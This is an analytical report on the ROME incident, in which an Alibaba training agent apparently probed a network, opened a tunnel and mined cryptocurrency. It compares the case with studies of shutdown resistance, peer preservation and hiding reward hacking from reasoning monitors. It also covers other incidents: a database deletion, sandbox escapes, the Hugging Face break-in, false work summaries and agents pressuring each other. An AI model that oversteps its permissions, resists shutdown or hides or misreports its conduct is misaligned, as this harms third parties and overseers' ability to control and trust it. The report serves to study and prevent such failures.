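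The DeepMind result is the most useful one for understanding ROME because it shows how an agent can seem to have its own motive when it is only trying too hard to do its task. But this explains a strange action only if the action could help with some interpretation of the task. Disabling a shutdown script helps a model finish a set of problems. Starting a miner does not help an agent repair a date function, however badly it has misunderstood the request. Mining might seem to help an agent that was told to explain unusual processor use on a server and found none. The shutdown experiments therefore make the security-audit story somewhat more believable, but give little support to the view that the agent was doing ordinary repairs.

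In Palisade's strongest results, the model broke a plain instruction. *Let It Flow* says that the agent violated "the assumed execution boundary", but does not report that anyone had told the agent where the boundary was. If the prompt did not mention outside connections, opening the tunnel was still bad because the developers did not want it, but it was not disobedience. Whether the agent would have obeyed a clear prohibition is unknown.

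### Prompts that stress the goal

Experimenters often write prompts that press a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and critics say these prompts cause the bad behaviour. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind researchers left such language out, scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The researchers added that companies almost never use such language in their own prompts in practice.

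The same article describes a study with contrasting results. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another model from being switched off, a behavior they called peer preservation. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts contained nothing about the importance of completing tasks or goals. Google's Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model it had a history of friendly interaction with. A prompt can still influence a model in other ways, though. Language models are very good at continuing stories, and telling a model about a friendly history before giving it access to the other model's off switch strongly hints at what the story is about.

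ROME's tasks presumably included no such dramatic scenario. That makes the incident more interesting than a staged experiment in one way, because nobody is known to have designed the tasks to encourage the agent to overstep.

The pressure to succeed may have come from the training itself. ROME's published reward was given only for passing every test, and repeated training on it could teach a model to put success first even if no prompt told it to. Experiments that change only the prompt can't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model before and after RL, using the same prompts.

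In earlier experiments by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models would blackmail a user in some scenarios to avoid being shut down. Their newer report, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), describes high-stakes experimental scenarios in which models working as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that recent models can do such things, but not how often they do them in ordinary work. The four behaviours do not include taking computing power or money for the agent's own use.

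The *honeypot* is the experimental design that comes closest to what the ROME case needs. In computer security, a honeypot is a system set up to attract attackers and observe them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, by Google DeepMind researchers, describes giving a model coding work in real internal codebases used for alignment research. The work itself gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by tampering with the software that monitors its reasoning, without the researchers planting any weaknesses in the code. They chose opportunities that a misaligned model might want to take but an aligned model would have no reason to take while doing its task.

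In the shutdown tests, a model that disables its off switch while solving problems may only be trying to solve them. That explanation would not cover a model that tampers with a monitor unrelated to its task, or an agent that mines cryptocurrency while repairing a date function. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's latest large model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is roughly what one would expect if models overstep mainly when doing so raises their reward, since gaming a grader can raise a score but mining could not, at least under the reward Alibaba published.

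### Anthropic's weakened sandbox

Anthropic has run tests that are closer to the probing and the tunnel than to the mining. In November 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for approved organisations that work in cybersecurity and biomedical research. The generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before the release, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded whether it used credentials (such as passwords or access keys) or files from outside it.

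Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the results.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference of 0.2 percentage points between the last two rows is negligible in practice. Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 scenarios per model to detect it reliably, whereas fifty would make the gap between either model and Mythos 5 obvious.

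Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes these as sandbox escapes, as much of the press did with ROME. The term covers anything from discovering an unknown flaw in the software that confines an agent to using a password that somebody left within reach. The latter is probably closer to what happens in a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses, and may well be closer to what happened at Alibaba, since nobody has described any technical barrier that the agent broke.

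The rate of overstepping fell from 39 percent in Mythos 5 to about 3 percent in Mythos 5.2, even though the later model is better at finding security flaws. This is good evidence against the common reading of ROME that any agent capable enough to run commands will eventually overstep its limits. Something Anthropic did between the two models must have caused the drop, most likely a change in training. ROME's behaviour may likewise have depended on details of its training that another team would have handled differently.

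But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose, as a worst case, that the model never oversteps when it suspects a test. If it was suspicious in half of the scenarios, an overall rate of 3.1 percent would mean a rate of 6.2 percent in the other half. If it was suspicious in nine scenarios out of ten, the rate in the rest would be 31 percent, not much better than Mythos 5. There is no particular reason to think that suspicion was that common in these scenarios or made that much difference, but a low rate is weaker evidence when the model often suspects a test. ROME was going through routine training tasks and had less reason to think that anyone was watching for misconduct, so in that respect an accident during training can be better evidence than an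 experiment.

Rates from such tests also can't be carried over to everyday work. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 (the safety report released with the model), Anthropic described certain kinds of overstepping that it found in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored. It judged that the model had been trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. Test rates and monitoring rates count different things, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful. Still, a behaviour that appears in a few percent of scenarios designed to tempt the model may be extremely rare without that temptation. If the mining was that rare, the team may have seen it only because it ran so many episodes.

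Both sets of results fit a helpful agent with poor judgment about limits better than an agent pursuing a project of its own. An agent may need someone else's key to finish its work. The probing of Alibaba's internal network could have been similar, with the agent looking for a missing file or package. The mining doesn't fit this pattern as well, because no agent in these tests took on a second, unrelated activity that used up resources its developers needed.

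### What a model's written reasoning can hide

The previous section suggested that a log in which the agent connects the mining with its task would support the resource-seeking explanation. A training run at Google shows why such logs need careful reading. Dragan and Popa describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by continuing to take them without writing about them. The incentives favored the second option, because shortcuts still earned a good score.

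Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for this small run, which did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that usually indicate reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2 percent at the start of training to about 36.4 percent by the end.

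This change can mislead anyone who relies on the model's reasoning to detect hacks. As a rough illustration, suppose the model committed 1,000 hacks in some period at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26 percent rise applies to the number of hacks, the model would commit 1,260 in the same period at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while those the model mentions would have fallen from 888 to 801. A reviewer who counted only admissions would therefore report a 10 percent improvement, even though total hacks had risen by 26 percent. A reviewer who only searched for suspicious words would see an even larger apparent improvement.

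Google also had a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about hacking in the other run, although two runs are limited evidence.

The comparison run is the more relevant of the two for ROME. Alibaba's published reward depended on the unit tests and ignored what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the team had no obvious way of teaching it to hide its plans. The credit formula did raise or lower the probability of the reasoning along with the command it led to, but based only on whether the run passed. If ROME behaved like the model in Google's comparison run, it should have written about its plans fairly openly, and its logs would be well worth reading. However, the team removed long-winded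 reasoning from the fine-tuning examples, so if ROME gave no reason for a command, that may be only because it had learned to give few reasons for anything.

A model's reasoning may contain no motive for its misconduct, even when the model is under no pressure to hide one. *Why do models task game* examines cases in which agents cheat on their tasks or misrepresent the work they have done, mainly with the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro. Often the reasoning before a false report contained only something like "Let me summarize what I've done", and the summary that followed was untrue. The researchers could not tell how much this reflected an intention to deceive and how much it reflected a habit that happened to produce false statements.

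In a different test, the researchers asked models about things that do not exist, such as an invented command-line tool, and recorded how often the models made up a plausible answer. Models that did this more often also tended to cheat more often as agents. This could mean that some models have a general tendency to produce output that looks right, whether or not it is. The researchers call the evidence weak and point out that both behaviors might come from the developer's priorities.

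A tendency of this sort would fit the imitation explanation of ROME's tunnel well. A model that produces whatever looks right at that point in a server log may write a tunnel command with no more thought than went into the false summaries. An engineer reading the log would find a deliberate-looking command with no stated reason, and might well describe the agent as "proactively initiating" a connection. The same log would also fit an agent that had a motive and did not write it down, so reading the log is not enough to tell the two apart.

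### What it would take to reproduce the behaviour

The most direct experiment would be to give the released ROME many ordinary coding tasks, with access to a GPU and a network, and see whether it mines cryptocurrency. The team has published the model and describes the systems around it in enough detail for others to build something similar. But the released model may have had safety training that the agent in the incident lacked, so even if it never mined, that would not show that the earlier agent couldn't have.

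Rare behaviour also takes many runs to study. If an agent mines in one episode in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. Comparing two conditions takes more. If RL triples that rate, 10,000 episodes before RL and 10,000 after would be expected to produce one case and then three, a difference that could easily be luck. With 100,000 each, the expected counts would be about ten and thirty, which would be fairly convincing. At ten minutes per episode, 200,000 episodes take about 33,000 hours, or two weeks on a hundred sandboxes running in parallel. That is within the means of a well-funded laboratory but a lot for a volunteer. *Let It Flow* describes ROCK, the team's sandbox manager, as able to run tens of thousands of environments simultaneously. By contrast, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a course participant who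 set out to repeat Palisade's whole set-up in a week, which is realistic only because the behaviour there is common and needs no training run.

The experiment would also have to be safe, because testing whether an agent will contact a mining pool means letting it try, and test environments can leak. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A sensible design would put the agent on a closed network with a fake mining pool and a fake outside server. Both would respond like real ones, so a miner could start and a tunnel could open, but every connection would stay inside the laboratory.

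The experiment would then have to vary the tasks and instructions. Half of the agents might repair date functions while the other half investigate a server with a supposedly suspicious process. If only the second group mined, that would strongly support the audit explanation. Within each group, some prompts should not mention the network, and others should forbid outside connections and any use of the GPU for other purposes. This step mattered most in the DeepMind reanalysis. An agent that mines only when the prompt doesn't forbid it has poor judgment, while one that mines despite the prohibition has a more serious problem. It would also help to make computing power plentiful in some runs and scarce in others, because an agent seeking resources for its task should seek them more when they are scarce.

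These experiments take a lot of resources because outsiders have to wait for the behaviour to appear. The Alibaba team already has logs of episodes in which it did, and could use them to run more informative tests with far fewer resources.

The team could begin by replaying an episode without the model. A simple script would issue the recorded commands in the same order in a fresh copy of the same sandbox. If a miner starts after a command that only installs a calendar library, the library launched it and the agent did not choose to mine. This might take an afternoon, and it would show whether a poisoned package was responsible in that episode, as long as the team still had the package version the agent installed.

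If the mining command turns out to be the agent's own, the team could let the agent continue from the moment just before it a thousand times. This requires saving and restarting the environment, which ROCK optionally supports. If the agent wrote a mining command in 20 of the 1,000 continuations, the team could delete one item from what the agent had read, perhaps an error message or a paragraph from a web page, and run another thousand. If the number fell to zero, the team would know that item had prompted the mining. The team could check the agent's stated reasons in the same way. If the agent wrote that it needed money to rent a faster machine, the team could give it one and see whether it still mines.

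The team could measure the effect of RL without running the agent. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a command in an old log. The team could feed the log up to the mining command into each saved version of ROME and record the probability each version assigns to that command. If the probability was already 2 percent before RL and stayed there, that would suggest that the model had picked up the command by imitation. If it rose from 0.01 percent to 2 percent during RL, that would support the team's claim that RL was responsible. The same measurement could help identify which model acted, since the model that wrote a log should usually assign it a higher probability than other models do. It would not be conclusive, because ROME had learned to imitate its teachers, and Alibaba can't obtain these probabilities for a closed model such as Claude.

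After the incident, the team ran the safety tests described in *Let It Flow*, which hide a trap in the prompt, project files or tools of a harmless task. These tests can show whether an agent falls for planted instructions or bad software, two of the rival explanations of the incident. But the team's own explanation was that the agent had misbehaved without any trap. Testing that would require running the tasks unaltered and counting how often the agent misbehaves.

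## Other reported cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions

Since 2025, users, companies and outside investigators have reported agents that exceeded their instructions while doing ordinary work, or during tests meant to measure something else. Some of these cases are much better documented than ROME, and in several the cause is known. The table compares ROME with seven other cases.

| Case | Instructions | What the agent did | Who recorded it | Outside confirmation | Harm |
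|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 2025 or January 2026 | Training tasks, text unpublished | Probed a network, opened a tunnel, mined cryptocurrency | The Alibaba team | None | Lost GPU time, amount unknown |
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing without permission | Deleted a live database | The user | Replit's chief executive acknowledged it | Data lost, then recovered |
| OpenClaw mailbox, February 2026 | Suggest deletions and wait for approval | Deleted emails in bulk | The owner | None | Deleted emails |
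| OpenClaw article, February 2026 | Contribute code to open-source projects | Published an attack on a maintainer | The maintainer | The article was public, and the operator came forward anonymously | Damage to a reputation |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Manage a cryptocurrency wallet | Gave away a large sum in tokens | A public ledger | For the transfer, but not for its cause | About $250,000 on paper |
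| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Solve hacking exercises in a sandbox | Broke into another company | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Two research groups and a security firm | Compromised servers, some private data taken |
| Amap, September and October 2026 | Answer questions about places, exact text unknown | Tried to get round a map service's protections | Volunteers | Public scan records, but the operator is unconfirmed | A little map data taken |
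| Qwen upload, October 2026 | Write a rule for detecting malware | Tried to send a file to a server in Beijing | Cohere, a competitor | None | None, because the sandbox blocked it |

### Mistakes and the access that made them costly

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program, and had repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

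This was clearer disobedience than anything in the ROME report, because Lemkin published the instruction the agent broke. But there is little reason to suspect a hidden goal. The agent was already working with the database, could delete it, and ran a destructive command. It later wrote that it had panicked, which is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones, a safeguard that works whatever the agent's reason was.

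OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to their email, files and messaging accounts. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes the fear and excitement its arrival caused. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox, suggest what to delete and wait for approval. It began deleting emails in bulk and continued despite messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

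Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long task grows too large, the surrounding program replaces the older part with a summary. The inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the instruction to wait was lost. Something similar could happen in a long training episode, which would explain why an agent crossed a limit set at the start, but not why it started a miner.

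Lobstar Wilde was a trading bot with its own *memecoin*, a cryptocurrency created largely as a joke. MEXC's *The AI That Went Rogue* (2026), a reposted news item about ROME, reports that a software error caused the bot to send an unknown user about $250,000 worth of its tokens. Press accounts at the time added that the recipient had asked the bot for a small sum to treat a sick uncle. If so, the plea may have prompted the bot to send something, but the amount was a mistake. The $250,000 figure overstates what the tokens could have sold for, because selling that many at once drives down the price of a minor currency.

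In all three cases the agent had more access than its work required. Replit's agent did not need to be able to delete live data, the OpenClaw agent only needed to read the mail, and Lobstar Wilde had no limit on what it could send. ROME's sandbox also allowed more than repairing code usually requires, since the agent could apparently reach an outside address and use a GPU. Broad access explains how an accident could do so much damage, but not why the agent acted as it did, so it is better to treat it as a condition that can accompany any of the other causes than as a separate kind of case.

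### When people supplied the intent

In June 2026 the Chinese agency CNCERT warned about third-party "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities much as apps do for a phone. Chang reports that sellers were marketing some of them as tools for bypassing a model's built-in restrictions or for cryptocurrency mining, which is banned in mainland China. CNCERT cited the risk of data leaks, suspended accounts and legal trouble, and advised people to use official sources and grant as few permissions as possible.

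An agent with such a skill might trigger firewall alerts similar to ROME's, even if its task did not mention mining. But whoever wrote the skill would have intended the mining, and in some cases so would the person who installed it. The agent's motives would be irrelevant. To tell the two situations apart, an investigator has to check what software the agent's environment contained. The Alibaba team did not report doing this.

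The article about a software maintainer is harder to classify. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code submitted by an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI contributors. Its operator later came forward anonymously, denied ordering the attack, and released the agent's personality file, which contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

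The operator says that a person gave the agent its attitude, and that the agent chose the target and the method. Outsiders can't verify this, and an operator has an obvious reason to blame the software. Still, the personality file makes the behaviour much easier to understand. If only the article had become public, the agent would have seemed to take offence on its own. The standing instructions behind ROME's episodes, which the team has not published in full, could likewise help explain what it did.

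### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was being tested on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared package service, reached the internet through it, and looked for solutions on other companies' systems.

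The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were involved. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in separately, so the account of it does not depend on OpenAI's reading of its own logs.

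METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, also investigated the incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a post with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigation was limited, though it still involved far more outside scrutiny than ROME has received. According to the preface, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and Greenblatt notes that OpenAI had defined which dates were in scope.

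OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to one of its models and found that certain kinds of cheating became more frequent as the run went on, including searching for hidden files, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of the tools provided. Training reinforced this behaviour. The Alibaba team blamed reinforcement learning for similar probing by ROME but gave no counts. OpenAI's figures make that part of the team's claim more plausible, but they don't support its claim about cryptocurrency mining.

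OpenAI also found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident were ones its models had never solved, so the agents overstepped mostly where they were stuck. Such tasks made up only 22 percent of ExploitGym (198 of 898). If the Alibaba team had compared the agent's bad episodes with task difficulty, readers would have a much better idea of whether the agent was trying to get something done.

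An agent may also have a reason that observers cannot see. Most of the OpenAI agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they had read the public version of the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Someone who knew only the real scoring rule would have concluded that the agents could not have been trying to improve their scores. This weakens the argument that ROME cannot have mined cryptocurrency to help with its task because mining would not have helped. ROME might have falsely believed that it would. But the OpenAI agents got their false belief from a real document about the test, and it is hard to think of a comparable source that would lead an agent repairing code to believe that it needed cryptocurrency.

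Some agents went further and stopped considering their own tasks. They gathered access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is better evidence of an AI seeking resources as a means to another goal than anything published about ROME, because OpenAI has quoted the agents' reasoning, including one agent's statement that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. The access they collected could help with hacking exercises, and OpenAI reports no mining or attempt to obtain money.

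Agents also manipulated one another, whether or not they meant to. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, but went ahead after another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. The same model under the same test conditions therefore behaved quite differently depending on what it had just read.

OpenAI's first reaction resembled that of the Alibaba team, which had initially suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought down the package service, OpenAI's security team treated the problem as an ordinary security incident, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. Another team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but those leading the security response did not know what it meant. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face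 only on 20 July.

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, whereas earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by accident. In Meta's case, the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Britain's AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. Martin thought the cases shared a lack of monitoring. ROME can't yet be classified this way because the team has not explained whether its outgoing connections got past a block or used a route that nobody had closed.

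### Agents in search of public data

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced agents that were using a public security scanner to get around limits on their own internet access. The scanner opens web pages for visitors and publishes the results, which left a public record of the agents' activity. Although the information they sought was mostly free to read, the agents also tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

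*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), by the same research group, Transluce, describes two more crude attempts, against an American education database and Canada's national archives. Both failed, and the researchers found no case in their data of agents obtaining anything that was not already public.

The case most closely connected to Alibaba began on 28 September 2026, when a large group of agents started using the same scanner to query Amap, Alibaba's map service. A group of volunteers noticed, and their report *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 2,600 attempts by 8 October. The agents sought data such as which entrance of a zoo most Amap users navigate to. When Amap blocked them, they tried access keys that companies had accidentally published, and looked for data on systems not meant for the public. Most attempts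 failed. The volunteers' earlier report, *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), lists a few results, including that 41 percent of users going to World Park in Beijing head for the East Gate.

The operator's instructions are unknown. The agents put far more effort into a trivial question than it warranted, which suggests that they failed to recognize when to stop. But someone may have told the agents to get the answers by any means available, in which case they broke Amap's rules without exceeding their instructions.

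The operator is also unconfirmed. The agents' code ran in a sandbox on Tencent's cloud, behind a proxy whose name resembles that of Tencent's Hunyuan models, and Perez and colleagues called Tencent only the likely source. Anyone can rent space on Tencent's cloud, though the proxy's name makes an outside customer less likely. One agent told the volunteers that it was in a Tencent sandbox, but agents are not reliable about themselves. More than 200 of the scans carried the label "claude", and Eicher and colleagues think the agents that called themselves Claude were probably mistaken. Determining whether ROME or one of its teachers did the mining is a similar problem, with much less evidence available.

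The volunteers published their first findings while the agents were still active, then added text to their website that only agents would see, inviting them to ask for help. Some agents replied. The agents' behaviour after that point is less useful as a record of what they would have done if left alone.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

The case most like ROME in kind became public on 26 October 2026, when the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. According to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model was taking a Microsoft test of security analysis. It had to write a rule for detecting malware that someone downloads to a temporary folder and then runs.

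Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 wrote that it would not use any tools, but then listed the contents of a temporary folder and checked which file-transfer programs were installed. It then read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to storage rented from Alibaba Cloud. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

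Cohere competes with Alibaba, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes. Cohere sells models to businesses, and its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* advertises advice on how businesses can protect themselves from untrusted models. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, quotes Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst's warning that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". This warning goes well beyond the single test, and Cohere's own figures hardly support it, since the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000.

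Commercial interest justifies checking the claim but not dismissing it. Cohere admitted that it could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or a leftover from training, and researchers whom TechCrunch consulted thought a leftover more likely. The upload was a harmless test string of the kind a developer would send to check a connection, and a spy would have little reason to steal it. The model could have learned to make such uploads in training if Alibaba's sandboxes saved files to that kind of storage, though nobody has shown that they did. The task may also have encouraged the upload, because a model writing a rule about suspicious transfers might stage one so that the rule has something to detect.

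The Qwen case makes the similar explanations of ROME's tunnel and mining somewhat more believable, because a model from the same company took a pointless network action during a security task. Cohere's disclosure is also a good example of a useful one, because it named the model, the test and an upper limit on the frequency. The model is public, so others can try to reproduce the result.

### Reuters on Chinese agents

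A Reuters investigation published on 29 September 2026 also discussed ROME. Reporters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or tests since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models had deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against limits. AsiaOne republished the article as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). Most cases came from controlled experiments, often designed to provoke failures. The reporters found no evidence that such an agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. ROME's tunnel does not contradict this finding, because the Alibaba team did not report that the model had copied itself to the outside machine.

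In *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals*, Stan (2026) summarises the passage on ROME as saying that the agent reached an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Брехня, фальсифікації та майнінг* (2026), also reports that security systems stopped the agent in time. The Alibaba team, however, did not report that the firewall ended the mining. Neither summary contains new evidence about ROME, so the incident's inclusion in the investigation is not independent confirmation.

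Stan also mentions two admissions by Chinese companies that are closer to real-world cases than the experiments are. DeepSeek disclosed in September that agents in its training system had tried to fake requests from users. Z.ai switched off features of its coding tool after the tool had sent users' code to servers abroad without consent. Z.ai's programmers, rather than an agent, may have caused this, either deliberately or by mistake. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

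### Where ROME falls

The deleted database, the deleted emails and the token transfer were mistakes, all made worse by broad permissions. Mining skills involve people using agents for their own ends, and a user who installs one without knowing what it does has been manipulated. The hostile article resulted from both an operator's instructions and the agent's initiative. The break-in at Hugging Face was also the agents' initiative, but most of it can be explained from the logs, which show agents trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. The Amap agents were probably doing something similar. The upload to Beijing remains unexplained, although the best guess is a habit from training.

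ROME remains one of the unexplained cases for now, and its three acts may have different explanations. The probing looks most like the behaviour that OpenAI saw increase during training, in which agents search a network for anything that might help them pass. The tunnel is more like the Qwen upload, an isolated connection with no apparent use. Broad permissions contributed to all three acts. A poisoned package or planted text could also have manipulated the agent.

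No agent in the other cases began mining cryptocurrency on its own, even though some cases involved much more capable models with access to other companies' servers. Only CNCERT's warning connects agents with mining, and there a person wanted the coins. This is a modest reason to look harder for a human source of ROME's mining, or for a task that suggested mining. The evidence is limited because eight cases that became famous for different reasons are not a fair sample of what agents do.

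### Why the list gives no rate

Most incident reports can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, because they give neither the number of times it happened nor the number of times it could have happened. Suppose one company runs 10 million episodes and its agent misbehaves in one of every 100,000, while another runs 100,000 episodes and its agent misbehaves in one of every 1,000. Each has 100 bad episodes. If each publishes one of them, readers see one incident from each company, even though the second company's agent misbehaves 100 times as often per episode.

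The published cases are only those that somebody noticed, understood and chose to disclose. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects "notable instances" of agent activity, which would include a tunnel with a cryptocurrency miner but usually not an agent that reads one file outside its folder. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, told Reuters that nobody outside the country knows whether China has had incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because they might go unreported. Reports can also appear months after the activity they describe. Cable and colleagues published in September 2026 but found agent activity going back to at least March, so part of the apparent surge that autumn came from people starting to look.

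Even a well-documented case can be counted in several ways. The break-in at Hugging Face can be counted as one incident, about 700 attacking agents, or 1,200 agents on a message board. The Amap agents produced 1,810 scans on 4 October alone, but these concerned only 213 places, more than eight scans per place on average. A database that counts incidents would give the Hugging Face break-in and the Qwen upload equal weight.

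The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. After the July incident, OpenAI tested how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A rate measured in ROME's training sandboxes, if the team published one, would therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would behave in a customer's office.

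Cohere's figure is one of the few given as a rate, at fewer than one upload attempt per 100,000 calls to the model. An agent may make many calls during one task, so the rate per task can be higher. At 40 calls per task, fewer than one task in 2,500 would contain an upload attempt. A company that runs 50,000 such tasks a month could have anywhere from none to about 20 with an attempt.

METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Calculating an incident rate would also require records of how many episodes each company ran, under what conditions, and what share were monitored.

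## Containing an agent during training

Tighter limits on the agent would have prevented or reduced the damage in most of the cases above, whatever the cause. *Let It Flow* presents ROCK, the Alibaba team's sandbox manager, as a secure system that gives every task its own sandbox and restricts what each sandbox can reach over the network. Yet the agent connected to an outside machine, and the team's first warning came from the cloud provider's firewall.

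### What ROCK was meant to prevent

ROCK consists of a central controller that starts sandboxes and assigns them to machines, a worker program on each machine, and a small proxy called Rocklet. Rocklet passes messages between the agent software and the sandbox. It also enforces the rules on the sandbox's outgoing network access. The team writes that a crash or damaged files in one sandbox do not affect other tasks on the same machine, and that the network rules limit the harm a misbehaving agent can do.

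A working rule that blocked connections to unknown outside addresses would have stopped the tunnel. The rules may have been off or too permissive, or the agent may have bypassed them. The team does not say which of these happened.

The team may have added some of the rules after the incident, since it describes ROCK as it was when the report came out. Such controls can also turn off automatically. Documentation on Mintlify for a different Alibaba sandbox project describes an outgoing filter that needs a particular system privilege. Without it, the filter prints a warning and stops enforcing its rules. ROCK may not work this way, but an engineer who runs thousands of sandboxes could easily miss such a warning.

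Permissive rules are at least as likely. According to ROCK's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, people who install ROCK from there need to give the sandbox network access so that it can install the software it depends on. An engineer could allow access to only a few package sites, but allowing access to everything is quicker. Some companies make unrestricted access the default. For example, sandboxes from E2B, which rents them out for agents, can reach the internet unless the customer restricts them, and E2B's *Internet access* explains how to do so.

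Getting round the rules could have meant anything from using a gap in a filter to exploiting a flaw in the software that confines the sandbox. The filter in the other Alibaba project currently checks only domain names, when programs look them up. It misses programs that connect directly to a numeric address, so the developers plan a second filter for the connections themselves. The team writes that ROME's tunnel went to "an external IP address". This wording would fit a similar gap, but engineers use the same phrase for any outside machine.

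The first two explanations seem more likely than the third. A reverse tunnel takes one ordinary command, and a team that found a hole in software it was releasing to the public would have had good reason to mention fixing it. If the rules were off or too permissive, press accounts of an escape overstate what happened.

### Keeping the sandbox away from internal machines

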